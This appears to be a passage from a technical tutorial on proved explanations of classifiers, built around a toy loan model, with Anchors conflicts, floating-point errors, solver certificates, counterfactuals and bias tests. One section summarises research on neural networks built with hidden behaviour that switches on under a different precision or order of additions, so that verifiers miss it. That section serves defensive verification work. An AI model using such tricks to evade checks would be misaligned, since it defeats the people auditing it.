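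When an explanation failed, Ignatiev and colleagues repaired it with the deletion algorithm, testing the features outside the proposed set first so that the proposed ones were more likely to stay. The repaired rule for the pit viper has six conditions, including having a tail, which the toad lacks.

This method does not guarantee a small change. Suppose a tool proposes $\{x_1\}$ for the loan applicant $(8, 3, 9)$. If the algorithm tests debt, then employment, then income, it returns $\{x_3\}$, which does not contain $x_1$.

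The more recent comparison in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, described in the previous section, points the same way for neural networks.

### Rules that contradict each other

Two rules can show that at least one of them is wrong, without any encoding of the model. Suppose a sampling tool proposes these two for the loan model:

- If income is at least 6 and debt is at most 5, approve.
- If income is at most 7, debt is at least 4.5 and employment is at most 7 years, reject.

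Under uniform sampling, the precision is 98.4% for the first rule and 99.5% for the second. But the applicant $(6.5, 4.8, 0)$ meets both premises, and the model rejects this applicant, so one of the two rules is wrong here. Two proved rules with different classes cannot overlap like this, because the model gives each applicant only one answer.

In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) looked for such conflicts in Anchors rules. They repeated the experiments from the original Anchors paper, with three datasets and four kinds of model, and collected the rules for all validation instances. They then used a SAT solver to check, for each pair of rules with different predictions, whether any input could meet both premises.

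Conflicts appeared in all 12 combinations of dataset and model. The share of conflicting pairs ranged from 0.25%, for a random forest on *recidivism*, to 9.38%, for logistic regression on *lending*. A neural network on *adult* had the most conflicting pairs, 3,212. These shares do not measure how many rules are wrong, because a wrong rule can conflict with many others or with none.

In Siala and colleagues' results for *lending*, the neural network had both the lowest test accuracy and the lowest share of conflicts. This does not support their suggestion that more accurate models have fewer conflicts.

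### What Anchors promises

Anchors is designed to find rules with high precision on a sampling distribution, not rules that hold everywhere, so a rule with a precision target of 95% may have exceptions. The 2019 test counted a rule as incorrect if it had even one counterexample, and did not measure how common the exceptions were.

Sampling works without access to the model's internals, and it keeps rules short. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) points out that even the smallest sufficient set may have too many features for people to understand. In their method, a constraint solver picks a set of at most $k$ features with the smallest error on a sample of the model's answers. The method has a statistical guarantee about the average error over many instances, and in their experiments its rules were more precise than those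 from Anchors.

The printed rule does not include the distribution, so someone who reads "if income is at least 6 and debt is at most 5, approve" can't tell whether it is a theorem or a 98.4% estimate. The estimate also depends on how the tool draws its samples, as with the probability thresholds described earlier.

### When the encoding differs from the running code

A proved rule can also fail, because the proof covers the encoding, not the program that makes the decisions. The most common cause is a step that the encoding leaves out. Suppose the deployed program rounds incomes down to whole numbers before it computes the score. The rule "if income is at least 6.5 and debt is at most 4.5, approve" is correct for the loan model as written, but the program changes the applicant $(6.5, 4.5, 0)$ to $(6, 4.5, 0)$, whose score is $-0.5$, and rejects the application.

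Scaling can cause the same problem if the encoding and the program use different constants. Code that fills in missing values can cause it too. Ties are another common source of mismatches. If the encoding approves when $s \ge 0$ but the deployed program approves only when $s > 0$, every rule whose worst case scores exactly 0 is wrong for that input.

Such differences can remain even when the encoding is built from an exported model file. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that common exchange formats for neural networks hide most implementation details, including the number format and numerical optimisations. One could verify the program code itself instead, but the same paper reports that software verifiers do not scale well to large networks.

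### Rounding

Solvers usually work with real numbers, while models run in floating-point arithmetic, which stores a fixed number of binary digits and rounds each result. The difference matters most when a rule covers an input that scores exactly at the approval threshold, because a small rounding error can then change the decision. For example, the rule "If employment is between 8 and 10 years, approve" covers an applicant with no income, no debt and eight years of employment, whose score is exactly the threshold of 0.

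With these whole numbers, the computer also gets exactly 0. But models often take scaled inputs. If we divide every quantity by 10, the second unit becomes $h_2 = \max(0, x_3 - 0.6)$, the score becomes $h_1 + h_2 - 0.2$, and the applicant has $x_3 = 0.8$. Binary arithmetic cannot represent 0.8, 0.6 or 0.2 exactly, so the computer uses the nearest numbers it has:

| Arithmetic | Score | Decision |
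|---|---|---|
| Exact | $0$ | approve |
| Double precision (64 bits) | $5.6 \times 10^{-17}$ | approve |
| Single precision (32 bits) | $-1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | reject |

Neural networks commonly run in single precision or less, where this rule fails at its endpoint. Encoding the stored constants instead of the decimals would have avoided this failure, because the subtractions are exact here. In longer sums, the additions also round, and the result can depend on their order. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$, which comes to 0 in double precision when computed from left to right, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ comes to 1.

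The small $\varepsilon$ that Onestep leaves between a bound and the nearest counterexample helps a little with rounding errors. In the scaled loan model, raising the lower bound by $10^{-6}$ would absorb the error. But $\varepsilon$ is chosen to keep the counterexample out of the range, without regard to the rounding errors of a particular network.

#### Failures on real networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such errors can break proofs about real networks. They used MIPVerify, a MILP-based verifier, on small convolutional networks for handwritten digits and colour photographs. Their search had three steps:

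1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just prove that no small change alters its class.
2. Find the allowed change that brings the network closest to another class.
3. Make tiny random adjustments, of about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per pixel, until the running network actually changes its answer.

The search covered 32 images from each dataset on five implementations of the same network in the PyTorch software library. It found a counterexample to the proved claim in 82 of 320 cases: 16 of 160 for digits and 66 of 160 for photographs. A fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82. An $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-6}$ is likely far too small to cover the hardest successful case, in which the predicted class had a lead of $3.2 \times 10^{-4}$.

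The images in these cases were adjusted to be borderline, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations for unaltered test images, within the distance certified as safe. Borderline cases also matter for interval rules because widening deliberately moves each bound to the point where the proof only just succeeds.

If nobody has tampered with the network, it should help to prove slightly more than one claims, for example by proving the rule for a slightly larger box. Jia and Rinard warn that such a margin gives no guarantee, partly because someone who controls the network can scale its scores to make rounding errors as large as they like. CROWN, a verifier that uses looser bounds, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images safe but none of the borderline versions, so its imprecision acted as a margin. Jia and Rinard also made CROWN give a wrong answer, but only with a network they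 had built for the purpose.

#### Networks that behave differently once deployed

Szász and colleagues designed networks to mislead a verifier. They added a unit that computes $\omega + 1 - \omega$ for a very large $\omega$, which gives 0 at one precision and 1 at a higher one. This output switches a hidden behaviour on or off. One of their digit classifiers was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another classifier's behaviour depended on the order of additions. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, it was 0.11% accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed them in batches of ten.

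All ten verifier configurations tested on these networks missed both the precision attack and the hardest attack based on the order of additions. None of the eight environments tested triggered the hidden behaviour in that hardest case, but some possible order of additions would. Such networks do not arise by accident, so the result matters mainly to anyone checking a model from an untrusted supplier.

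There is no easy general fix. Jia and Rinard discuss exact solvers, but these would probably be too slow, and their results hold only if the deployed model also computes exactly. A solver that rounds conservatively is more practical, but its proof depends on the details of one implementation. The cleanest option is a model whose arithmetic has no rounding error, such as a binarised network. Forests with majority voting should be nearly as safe, because they only compare features with thresholds and count votes. The remaining risk is that the program stores a threshold or an input at a different precision from the encoding.

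### Bugs in the solver

Solvers also make mistakes. Jia and Rinard mention reports that MIPVerify and another verifier, Reluplex, occasionally gave incorrect results on large benchmarks. MILP solvers accept small violations of their constraints. If a solver treats a 0/1 variable with value $10^{-6}$ as 0, a big-M constraint with a bound of 1,000 allows a unit that should output 0 to output 0.001. The solver can then report a counterexample that does not exist.

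A false counterexample is easy to catch by running it through the model. A wrong "no solution" answer is harder to detect, because there is no input to try. Some solvers make this answer checkable by producing a proof certificate that a much simpler program can verify.

For the employment rule, the certificate could be a list of inequalities to add up:

$$x_3 \ge 8, \qquad h_2 \ge x_3 - 6, \qquad h_1 \ge 0 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad h_1 + h_2 \ge 2.$$

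This contradicts the condition for rejection, $h_1 + h_2 < 2$. The checker only has to confirm that the inequalities belong to the encoding and that the sum is right. If the solver had to try a unit both on and off, the certificate is a tree with one such sum at the end of each branch. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the tree can grow exponentially with the number of units.

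The neural network verifier Marabou can produce these trees. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) tested this on 180 queries. The checker rejected the sums at 77 branch ends, although Marabou's final answers were correct. Marabou's built-in checker also uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors too, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement written in the theorem prover Imandra, which lets its developers prove the checker itself correct. Marabou supports certificates for only some of its features, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024).

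Work on certifying explanations is at an early stage. In his 2024 survey, Marques-Silva mentions only initial work on monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature never lowers the predicted class. An interval rule needs a certificate only for the final "no solution" answer, because the counterexamples that show each feature is necessary can be checked by running the model. Even a valid certificate covers only the formula, so it cannot show whether the formula leaves out a preprocessing step.

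### A short checking procedure

A few inexpensive tests on the deployed program catch many of these problems:

1. **Compare the encoding with the program.** Draw inputs from both the domain and real data, and add some that lie on thresholds or produce ties. For each one, fix every feature in the encoding and compare the resulting class and scores with the program's. Note the largest difference in scores.
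2. **Run the counterexamples.** The deletion algorithm and widening produce counterexamples anyway. If the program gives one of them the original class, look for an error in the encoding, the tie-breaking or the solver's tolerance.
3. **Probe the endpoints.** Ask the solver for the lowest score under the premise, and run that input and its close neighbours through the program. Use the same precision, hardware and batch size as in deployment. For the employment rule, the input to try is $(0, 0, 8)$.
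4. **Leave a margin.** If the lowest score is not clearly larger than the largest difference from step 1, narrow the rule and prove it again. Raising the employment bound from 8 to 8.01 years raises the lowest score from 0 to 0.01, and reduces coverage only from 20% to 19.9%.

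## What an interval rule says about a model and what it does not

For the applicant $(8, 3, 9)$, one correct interval rule is "if employment is between 8 and 10 years, approve". The proof shows that the encoded loan model rejects nobody in the domain with eight or more years of employment. Two counterexamples show that the rule is no narrower than it has to be. The model rejects $(0, 0, 0)$, so the condition on employment is needed, and it rejects $(0, 0, 7.99)$, so the lower bound cannot be 7.99.

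It is easy to read more into the rule than this.

### Sufficient but not necessary

The rule does not imply that the model rejects people with less than eight years of employment. Under a uniform distribution, the model approves 34% of them, and these make up 58% of all approvals.

Darwiche and Hirth call a characteristic of an instance necessary for a decision if it appears in every sufficient feature set. The loan applicant has no necessary characteristic, since $\{x_3\}$ and $\{x_1, x_2\}$ share no feature. In their setting, where every feature is yes/no, changing one necessary feature always changes the decision, but changing a second one can change it back. Their example is a classifier that outputs "yes" when $z$ is true and $x$ and $y$ are equal. If all three are true, each is necessary. Changing $x$ alone then gives "no", but changing both $x$ and $y$ gives "yes" again.

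Darwiche and Hirth reserve the word "because" for decisions with only one sufficient feature set. By that standard, "the model approved the applicant because of nine years of employment" is wrong, since income and debt would have been enough. "The model would approve the applicant even with no employment, because income is 8 and debt is 3" is correct, since $\{x_1, x_2\}$ is the only sufficient set for the changed applicant $(8, 3, 0)$.

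### Counterfactual explanations

Someone whose application fails usually wants to know what would change the decision. Take the applicant $(4, 5, 2)$, who scores $-2$. In their 2026 paper on counterfactuals, Ignatiev and colleagues start from an account by the philosophers Stalnaker and Lewis. On this account, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in all the worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. For a classifier, the worlds are inputs, and the most similar ones differ from the instance in the fewest features. One change is enough for this applicant, and there are three ways to make it:

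$$x_1 \ge 7 \quad\text{or}\quad x_2 \le 2 \quad\text{or}\quad x_3 \ge 8.$$

This is a complete answer, but it can be very long for larger models. Ignatiev and colleagues tried to list all the closest alternatives for 3,755 predictions of boosted trees. The search reached its five-minute limit on 428 of them, and one of the finished lists had 17,697 entries.

Each of their conjunctive counterfactuals, introduced in the section on widening, gives one way to change the decision, not every way. One for this applicant is to raise income to 7 and keep debt at 5, which leads to approval regardless of employment. Another is to raise employment to 8 years, which leads to approval regardless of income and debt.

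The second counterfactual relies on the same fact as the interval rule for employment. Any rejected applicant can get approved by meeting the conditions of an approval rule, although the rule may require more changes than necessary. To satisfy the rule "if income is between 6 and 10 and debt is between 0 and 4, approve", the applicant $(4, 5, 2)$ would have to change both income and debt, when changing either one is enough for approval.

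Computing a conjunctive counterfactual takes three steps:

1. Find a contrastive set and an input that shows the change, here $\{x_1\}$ and $(7, 5, 2)$.
2. Find a sufficient feature set for this new input, here $\{x_1, x_2\}$.
3. Change the features in the contrastive set, and keep the other features of the sufficient set at their old values.

This works because every sufficient set for the new input contains all the changed features. If a sufficient set left one out, that feature could return to its old value without changing the new prediction, so the contrastive set would not have been minimal.

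The experiments used 21 tabular datasets with 7 to 60 features. The neural networks had two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. These are averages, except for the row on single inputs:

| | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Features to change | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Features to keep at their old values | 8.2 | 20.6 |
| Share of features left free | 58.3% | 17.4% |
| Counterfactuals that cover only a single input | 0.2% | 21.8% |
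| Time (s) | 2.10 | 0.31 |

For the networks, the advice is short but comes with about 20 conditions on what must stay the same. Choosing a new input further from the decision boundary helped a little, raising the share of free features to 22.2% and lowering the share of single-input counterfactuals to 11.8%.

Ignatiev and colleagues also compared their method with DiCE, a popular tool that searches for individual inputs with a different prediction. DiCE changed fewer features in 13% of cases for the trees and 20% for the networks, which is possible because a contrastive set is minimal but not always the smallest. But some of DiCE's changes were unnecessary. When Ignatiev and colleagues computed a sufficient feature set for each of DiCE's inputs, the set left out at least one changed feature in 22.6% of cases for the trees and 9.2% for the networks, so those features could have kept their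 old values.

### One explanation among several

The rule for employment does not include income or debt, but the model uses both. The other sufficient set, $\{x_1, x_2\}$, explains the same decision without employment. Anyone who sees only one of these explanations could wrongly conclude that the model does not use the missing features.

Relevance, defined in the section on minimal sets, avoids this mistake because a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set. All three features are relevant to the approval of $(8, 3, 9)$. But relevance applies only to a single prediction. For the applicant $(2, 5, 9)$, the only sufficient set is $\{x_3\}$, so income and debt are irrelevant to this approval, although they help determine many others.

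Formal feature attribution replaces the yes-or-no answer with a number. As *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* defines it, a feature's attribution is the share of all sufficient sets that contain it:

$$\text{FFA}(i) = \frac{\text{number of sufficient feature sets that contain } i}{\text{number of sufficient feature sets}}.$$

The paper describes this as an unbiased measure of a feature's influence. Giving every set equal weight avoids favouring one explanation over the others, but it is still a choice. For the loan applicant, the measure gives all three features an attribution of 1/2, even though employment alone is enough for approval and income is enough only together with debt.

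The corrected SHAP scores of Létoffé and colleagues weight the features differently. Add the features to an empty set one at a time, and note which one makes the set sufficient. A feature's score is the share of all possible orders in which it is the one. For the loan applicant, employment completes the set in four of the six orders, and income and debt in one each:

| Feature | Formal feature attribution | Corrected SHAP score |
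|---|---|---|
| Income | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Debt | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Employment | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Both measures are zero for irrelevant features and positive for relevant ones, so they produce the same set of relevant features but not the same importance scores.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP, a tool for computing the corrected scores, with ordinary SHAP on 11 datasets. They measured the overlap between the two tools' top five features on a scale from 0 to 1 and concluded that there was essentially no correlation. That conclusion is too strong for the small datasets, since the average overlap was 0.84 on *iris* and 0.70 on *mux6*. It was below 0.45 on most of the larger datasets and 0 on images of digits. In this experiment, nuSHAP checked sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, so its scores are not based on proofs about the whole domain.

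#### Choosing the convenient explanation

A bank that would rather not discuss debt can truthfully present the employment rule. It can get this rule without computing several explanations and picking one, because the deletion algorithm will drop debt if the bank tests debt first.

One safeguard is to fix the testing order before anyone knows which decisions need explaining. Another is to give all the sufficient sets together, which Darwiche and Hirth call the complete reason. For the loan applicant, it is "nine years of employment, or an income of 8 with a debt of 3". Their method computes it without listing the sets one by one. If the classifier is already available as a suitable logical circuit, this takes time proportional to the circuit's size. The result is another circuit, which software can query but few people could read.

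The complete reason is not a necessary condition either. Someone who meets none of its alternatives can still get the same decision, but only for reasons that do not apply to the original applicant. For example, the applicant $(10, 5, 0)$ has neither nine years of employment nor an income of 8 with a debt of 3, but the model still approves them.

### The class, not the confidence

The applicant $(8, 3, 9)$ scores 6, but the employment rule also covers $(0, 0, 8)$, who scores 0 and is only just approved. If the score were a log-odds, as in many boosted-tree models, the model's confidence would be 99.8% for the first applicant and 50% for the second. The rule guarantees approval for both without distinguishing between them.

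*Beyond Explaining Predictions* measures this weakness with the "minimum confidence threshold", which is the lowest score of any input that meets the premise (or the highest, for a negative prediction). The user can require a minimum score $\tau$, up to the instance's own score. The deletion algorithm stays the same except that it frees a feature only if the lowest score remains at least $\tau$. Its proof of minimality still holds because fixing more features can never reduce the lowest score.

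For the loan applicant, the minimal sets depend on $\tau$ as follows:

| Required score $\tau$ | Minimal feature sets |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | $\{x_3\}$ and $\{x_1, x_2\}$ |
| above 1, up to 3 | $\{x_1, x_2\}$ |
| above 3, up to 6 | $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$ |

At $\tau = 2$, adding features to $\{x_3\}$ until it meets the required score would give all three features, but $\{x_1, x_2\}$ is enough. The paper therefore recommends computing the set from scratch when the required score changes.

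Widening weakens the guarantee further. With employment fixed at exactly nine years, the lowest score is 1. Widening moves the bound until the lowest score reaches 0, which gives the range $[8, 10]$. If we require a score of at least 1 during widening as well, the range is $[9, 10]$ and the rule covers 10% of the input space instead of 20%.

The experiments in *Beyond Explaining Predictions* used boosted trees and fixed values, without widening, and explained 100 predictions per class on each of four datasets. The table gives averages for the positive class. The stricter sets had to guarantee at least 75% of the instance's own score, and the confidence values are the scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

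| Dataset (features) | Confidence for the instance | Guaranteed by ordinary set | Features in ordinary set | Guaranteed by stricter set | Features in stricter set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (10) | 0.84 | 0.59 | 3.52 | 0.81 | 5.29 |
| Adult (14) | 0.87 | 0.58 | 4.86 | 0.84 | 6.69 |
| Mushroom (22) | 0.99 | 0.62 | 3.30 | 0.99 | 8.03 |
| Spambase (57) | 0.92 | 0.52 | 13.25 | 0.89 | 19.12 |

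Ordinary sufficient sets guaranteed little more than a majority, even when the model's confidence in its prediction was close to 100%. The pattern was the same for the negative class, though ordinary sets did better on the Mushroom dataset.

The paper calls the extra length modest, but it measures the increase as a share of all the features in the dataset. The stricter sets were 38% longer than the ordinary ones on Adult and more than twice as long on Mushroom. A lower threshold requires fewer extra features. At 50% of the instance's score, the sets for Adult guaranteed a confidence of 0.79 with 5.60 features.

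For 1% to 34% of the predictions, depending on the dataset and class, the algorithm found a feature set that was no larger but had a stronger guarantee. Two explanations of the same length can therefore differ in the strength of their guarantees, and whoever presents them has to choose between them.

A confidence guarantee still concerns only the model's own score. A model can be 99% confident and wrong.

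### Inputs and outputs, not mechanisms or causes

An interval rule describes which outputs go with which inputs, so two models that always give the same answer have the same rules, however differently they work. The loan model approves a loan exactly when at least one of the three inequalities found earlier holds ($x_1 - x_2 \ge 2$, $x_3 \ge 8$ or $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 \ge 8$). A program that only checks these inequalities has no hidden units and computes no score, but it has the same interval rules as the network. The rule for employment therefore cannot show whether a model has a hidden unit for long employment.

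*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* gives an example of a correct explanation that does not follow the order of the computation. An automaton, whose steps are all visible, reads the word "bbbbb" one letter at a time and accepts it. The third letter is enough to explain the result, because the automaton accepts every five-letter word with a "b" in that position. Following the steps suggests a longer explanation, the first two letters, because they already lead to an accepting state.

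The name "abductive explanation" can mislead. Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes human abduction as forming several hypotheses about what caused a surprising event, judging how plausible each one is, and choosing the best. A formal abductive explanation only needs a premise that guarantees the prediction and contains no unnecessary conditions, whether or not it is plausible or identifies a cause in the world.

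This matters when someone acts on an explanation. In the loan model, raising income alone never lowers the score. Suppose the applicant $(2, 5, 9)$, approved because of long employment, takes a better-paid job that raises income to 6 and resets employment to zero. The new score is $1 + 0 - 2 = -1$, and the model rejects the application. The applicant could not change income without also changing employment. Conjunctive counterfactuals have the same limitation. "Raise income to 7 and keep debt at 5" is correct about the model, but the solver does not check whether anyone can do it.

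A proof also does not show that the model's decisions are good. The employment rule is true of the model even if people with long employment and no income rarely repay their loans, in which case the model is wrong to approve them. One could prove interval rules just as well about a network trained on random labels. The bank needs repayment data to find out whether applicants who meet a rule repay their loans.

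### Using rules to detect bias

A correct rule can still show that a model uses a feature it should not. Darwiche and Hirth call a feature, such as gender or ethnicity, protected if decisions should not depend on it. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change it, and a classifier biased if it makes at least one biased decision.

They prove that a decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient sets contains a protected feature. If some sufficient set contains no protected feature, the decision stays the same whatever values the protected features take. Conversely, if the protected features cannot change the decision, the other features together are sufficient, and the deletion algorithm can find a minimal set among them.

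In their example, a college admits applicants who have good grades and either passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Gender and hometown are protected features. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich hometown. His sufficient sets are {grades, gender} and {grades, hometown}. Both include a protected feature, so his admission is biased. He would still be admitted if only his gender or only his hometown changed, so a test that changes one protected feature at a time would miss the bias.

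An auditor can test a decision for bias with a single solver query, without listing all the sufficient sets. The query fixes every unprotected feature at the instance's value and frees all the protected ones at once. If the solver finds a counterexample, the decision is biased.

A sufficient set can also reveal bias in the model's other decisions. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown, but is not male. Her sufficient sets are {grades, exam} and {grades, hometown}. Her own admission is unbiased because her grades and exam result are enough for it. But {grades, hometown} shows that the classifier is biased. Among applicants who have good grades, did not pass the exam and are not male, it admits those from a rich hometown and rejects the rest.

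The loan model illustrates the proof. Suppose employment were protected, perhaps because it stands in for age. The approval of $(8, 3, 9)$ would be unbiased, because the sufficient set $\{x_1, x_2\}$ excludes employment. But $\{x_3\}$ is also a sufficient set, and the deletion algorithm kept employment in it because of the counterexample $(0, 0, 0)$. Changing only that applicant's employment to nine years gives $(0, 0, 9)$, which meets the premise and is approved. The two applicants differ only in the protected feature but receive different decisions. The same step produces such a pair from any sufficient set with protected features.

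A single explanation that contains a protected feature proves that the model is biased, but not that this decision is. If the decision has any explanation without a protected feature, the decision is unbiased, though the model may still be biased. A college that shows Lisa only {grades, exam} explains her decision truthfully but hides the other set, which would prove that the model is biased.

#### Limits of the test

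The test finds only features that someone has marked as protected and that the model takes as inputs. If a model does not take ethnicity as an input but uses postcodes that closely correlate with it, no sufficient set will contain ethnicity. Darwiche and Hirth include postcodes among their examples of protected features, which solves the problem for proxies people already know about. The test would also miss a combination of features that seem harmless individually but together reveal a person's group.

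Background constraints can produce false alarms, in which a rule mentions a feature that the model does not use. Suppose a model approves everyone with an income of at least 5, regardless of gender, and the constraints require every woman in the domain to have an income of at least 6. Gender alone is then sufficient for a woman's approval. The proof above fails here because the changed applicant may break the constraints. Without constraints the proof works, but the pair it produces may include a person who could not exist.

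A search that misses some sufficient sets can also mislead. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier that answers "yes" if $x$ and $z$ are true, or if $y$ is true and $z$ is false. When all three are true, the sufficient sets are $\{x, z\}$ and $\{x, y\}$, but an algorithm they criticise may find only $\{x, z\}$. If $z$ is protected, the decision looks biased, but it is not, because $\{x, y\}$ is sufficient without $z$. Methods that keep a feature whenever a query is too hard to answer carry a similar risk.

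One pair of inputs is enough to prove bias, so a correct positive result does not show whether the protected feature changes half of all decisions or one in a billion. A model that passes for every input can still approve one group far more often than another, because the groups differ in other features.

### Evidence on how people use such rules

The experiments described so far on proved interval rules measured length, coverage and running time. They did not test whether people understand the rules or prefer them to other explanations.

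The closest evidence comes from *Beyond Attribution* (2024), which studied a related kind of rule. Participants saw an image, a prediction by the vision model YOLOv8 and an explanation, then predicted whether the model would give other images the same label. The explanation was either a set of importance scores for concepts in the image or a sufficient condition found with an extended version of Anchors. Participants' precision was 8.1% higher and their coverage 3.0% higher with sufficient conditions than with importance scores. In a separate task, their precision was 14.2% higher and their coverage 6.8% higher with counterfactuals than with importance scores.

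These results suggest that conditions help people predict a model's behaviour better than scores do, but the findings don't transfer directly to interval rules. The study used concepts in pictures, which are easier to recognise than numerical ranges. Its conditions came from sampling, so it did not test whether a proof gives the reader any further help. The task also suited sufficient conditions, which are designed for predicting when the label stays the same.

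Length probably matters more for proved rules. In the 2026 experiments of Ignatiev and colleagues, an ordinary sufficient set had 9 features on average for boosted trees and almost 20 for neural networks. Létoffé and colleagues looked only at the top five features in their comparison, reasoning that people can grasp only a few at once.

A simple, direct test would be to show people the rule "if employment is between 8 and 10 years, approve" and ask what the model decides for someone with seven years. The rule does not determine that decision, so the share of people who answer "reject" would measure how often they mistake a sufficient condition for a necessary one.
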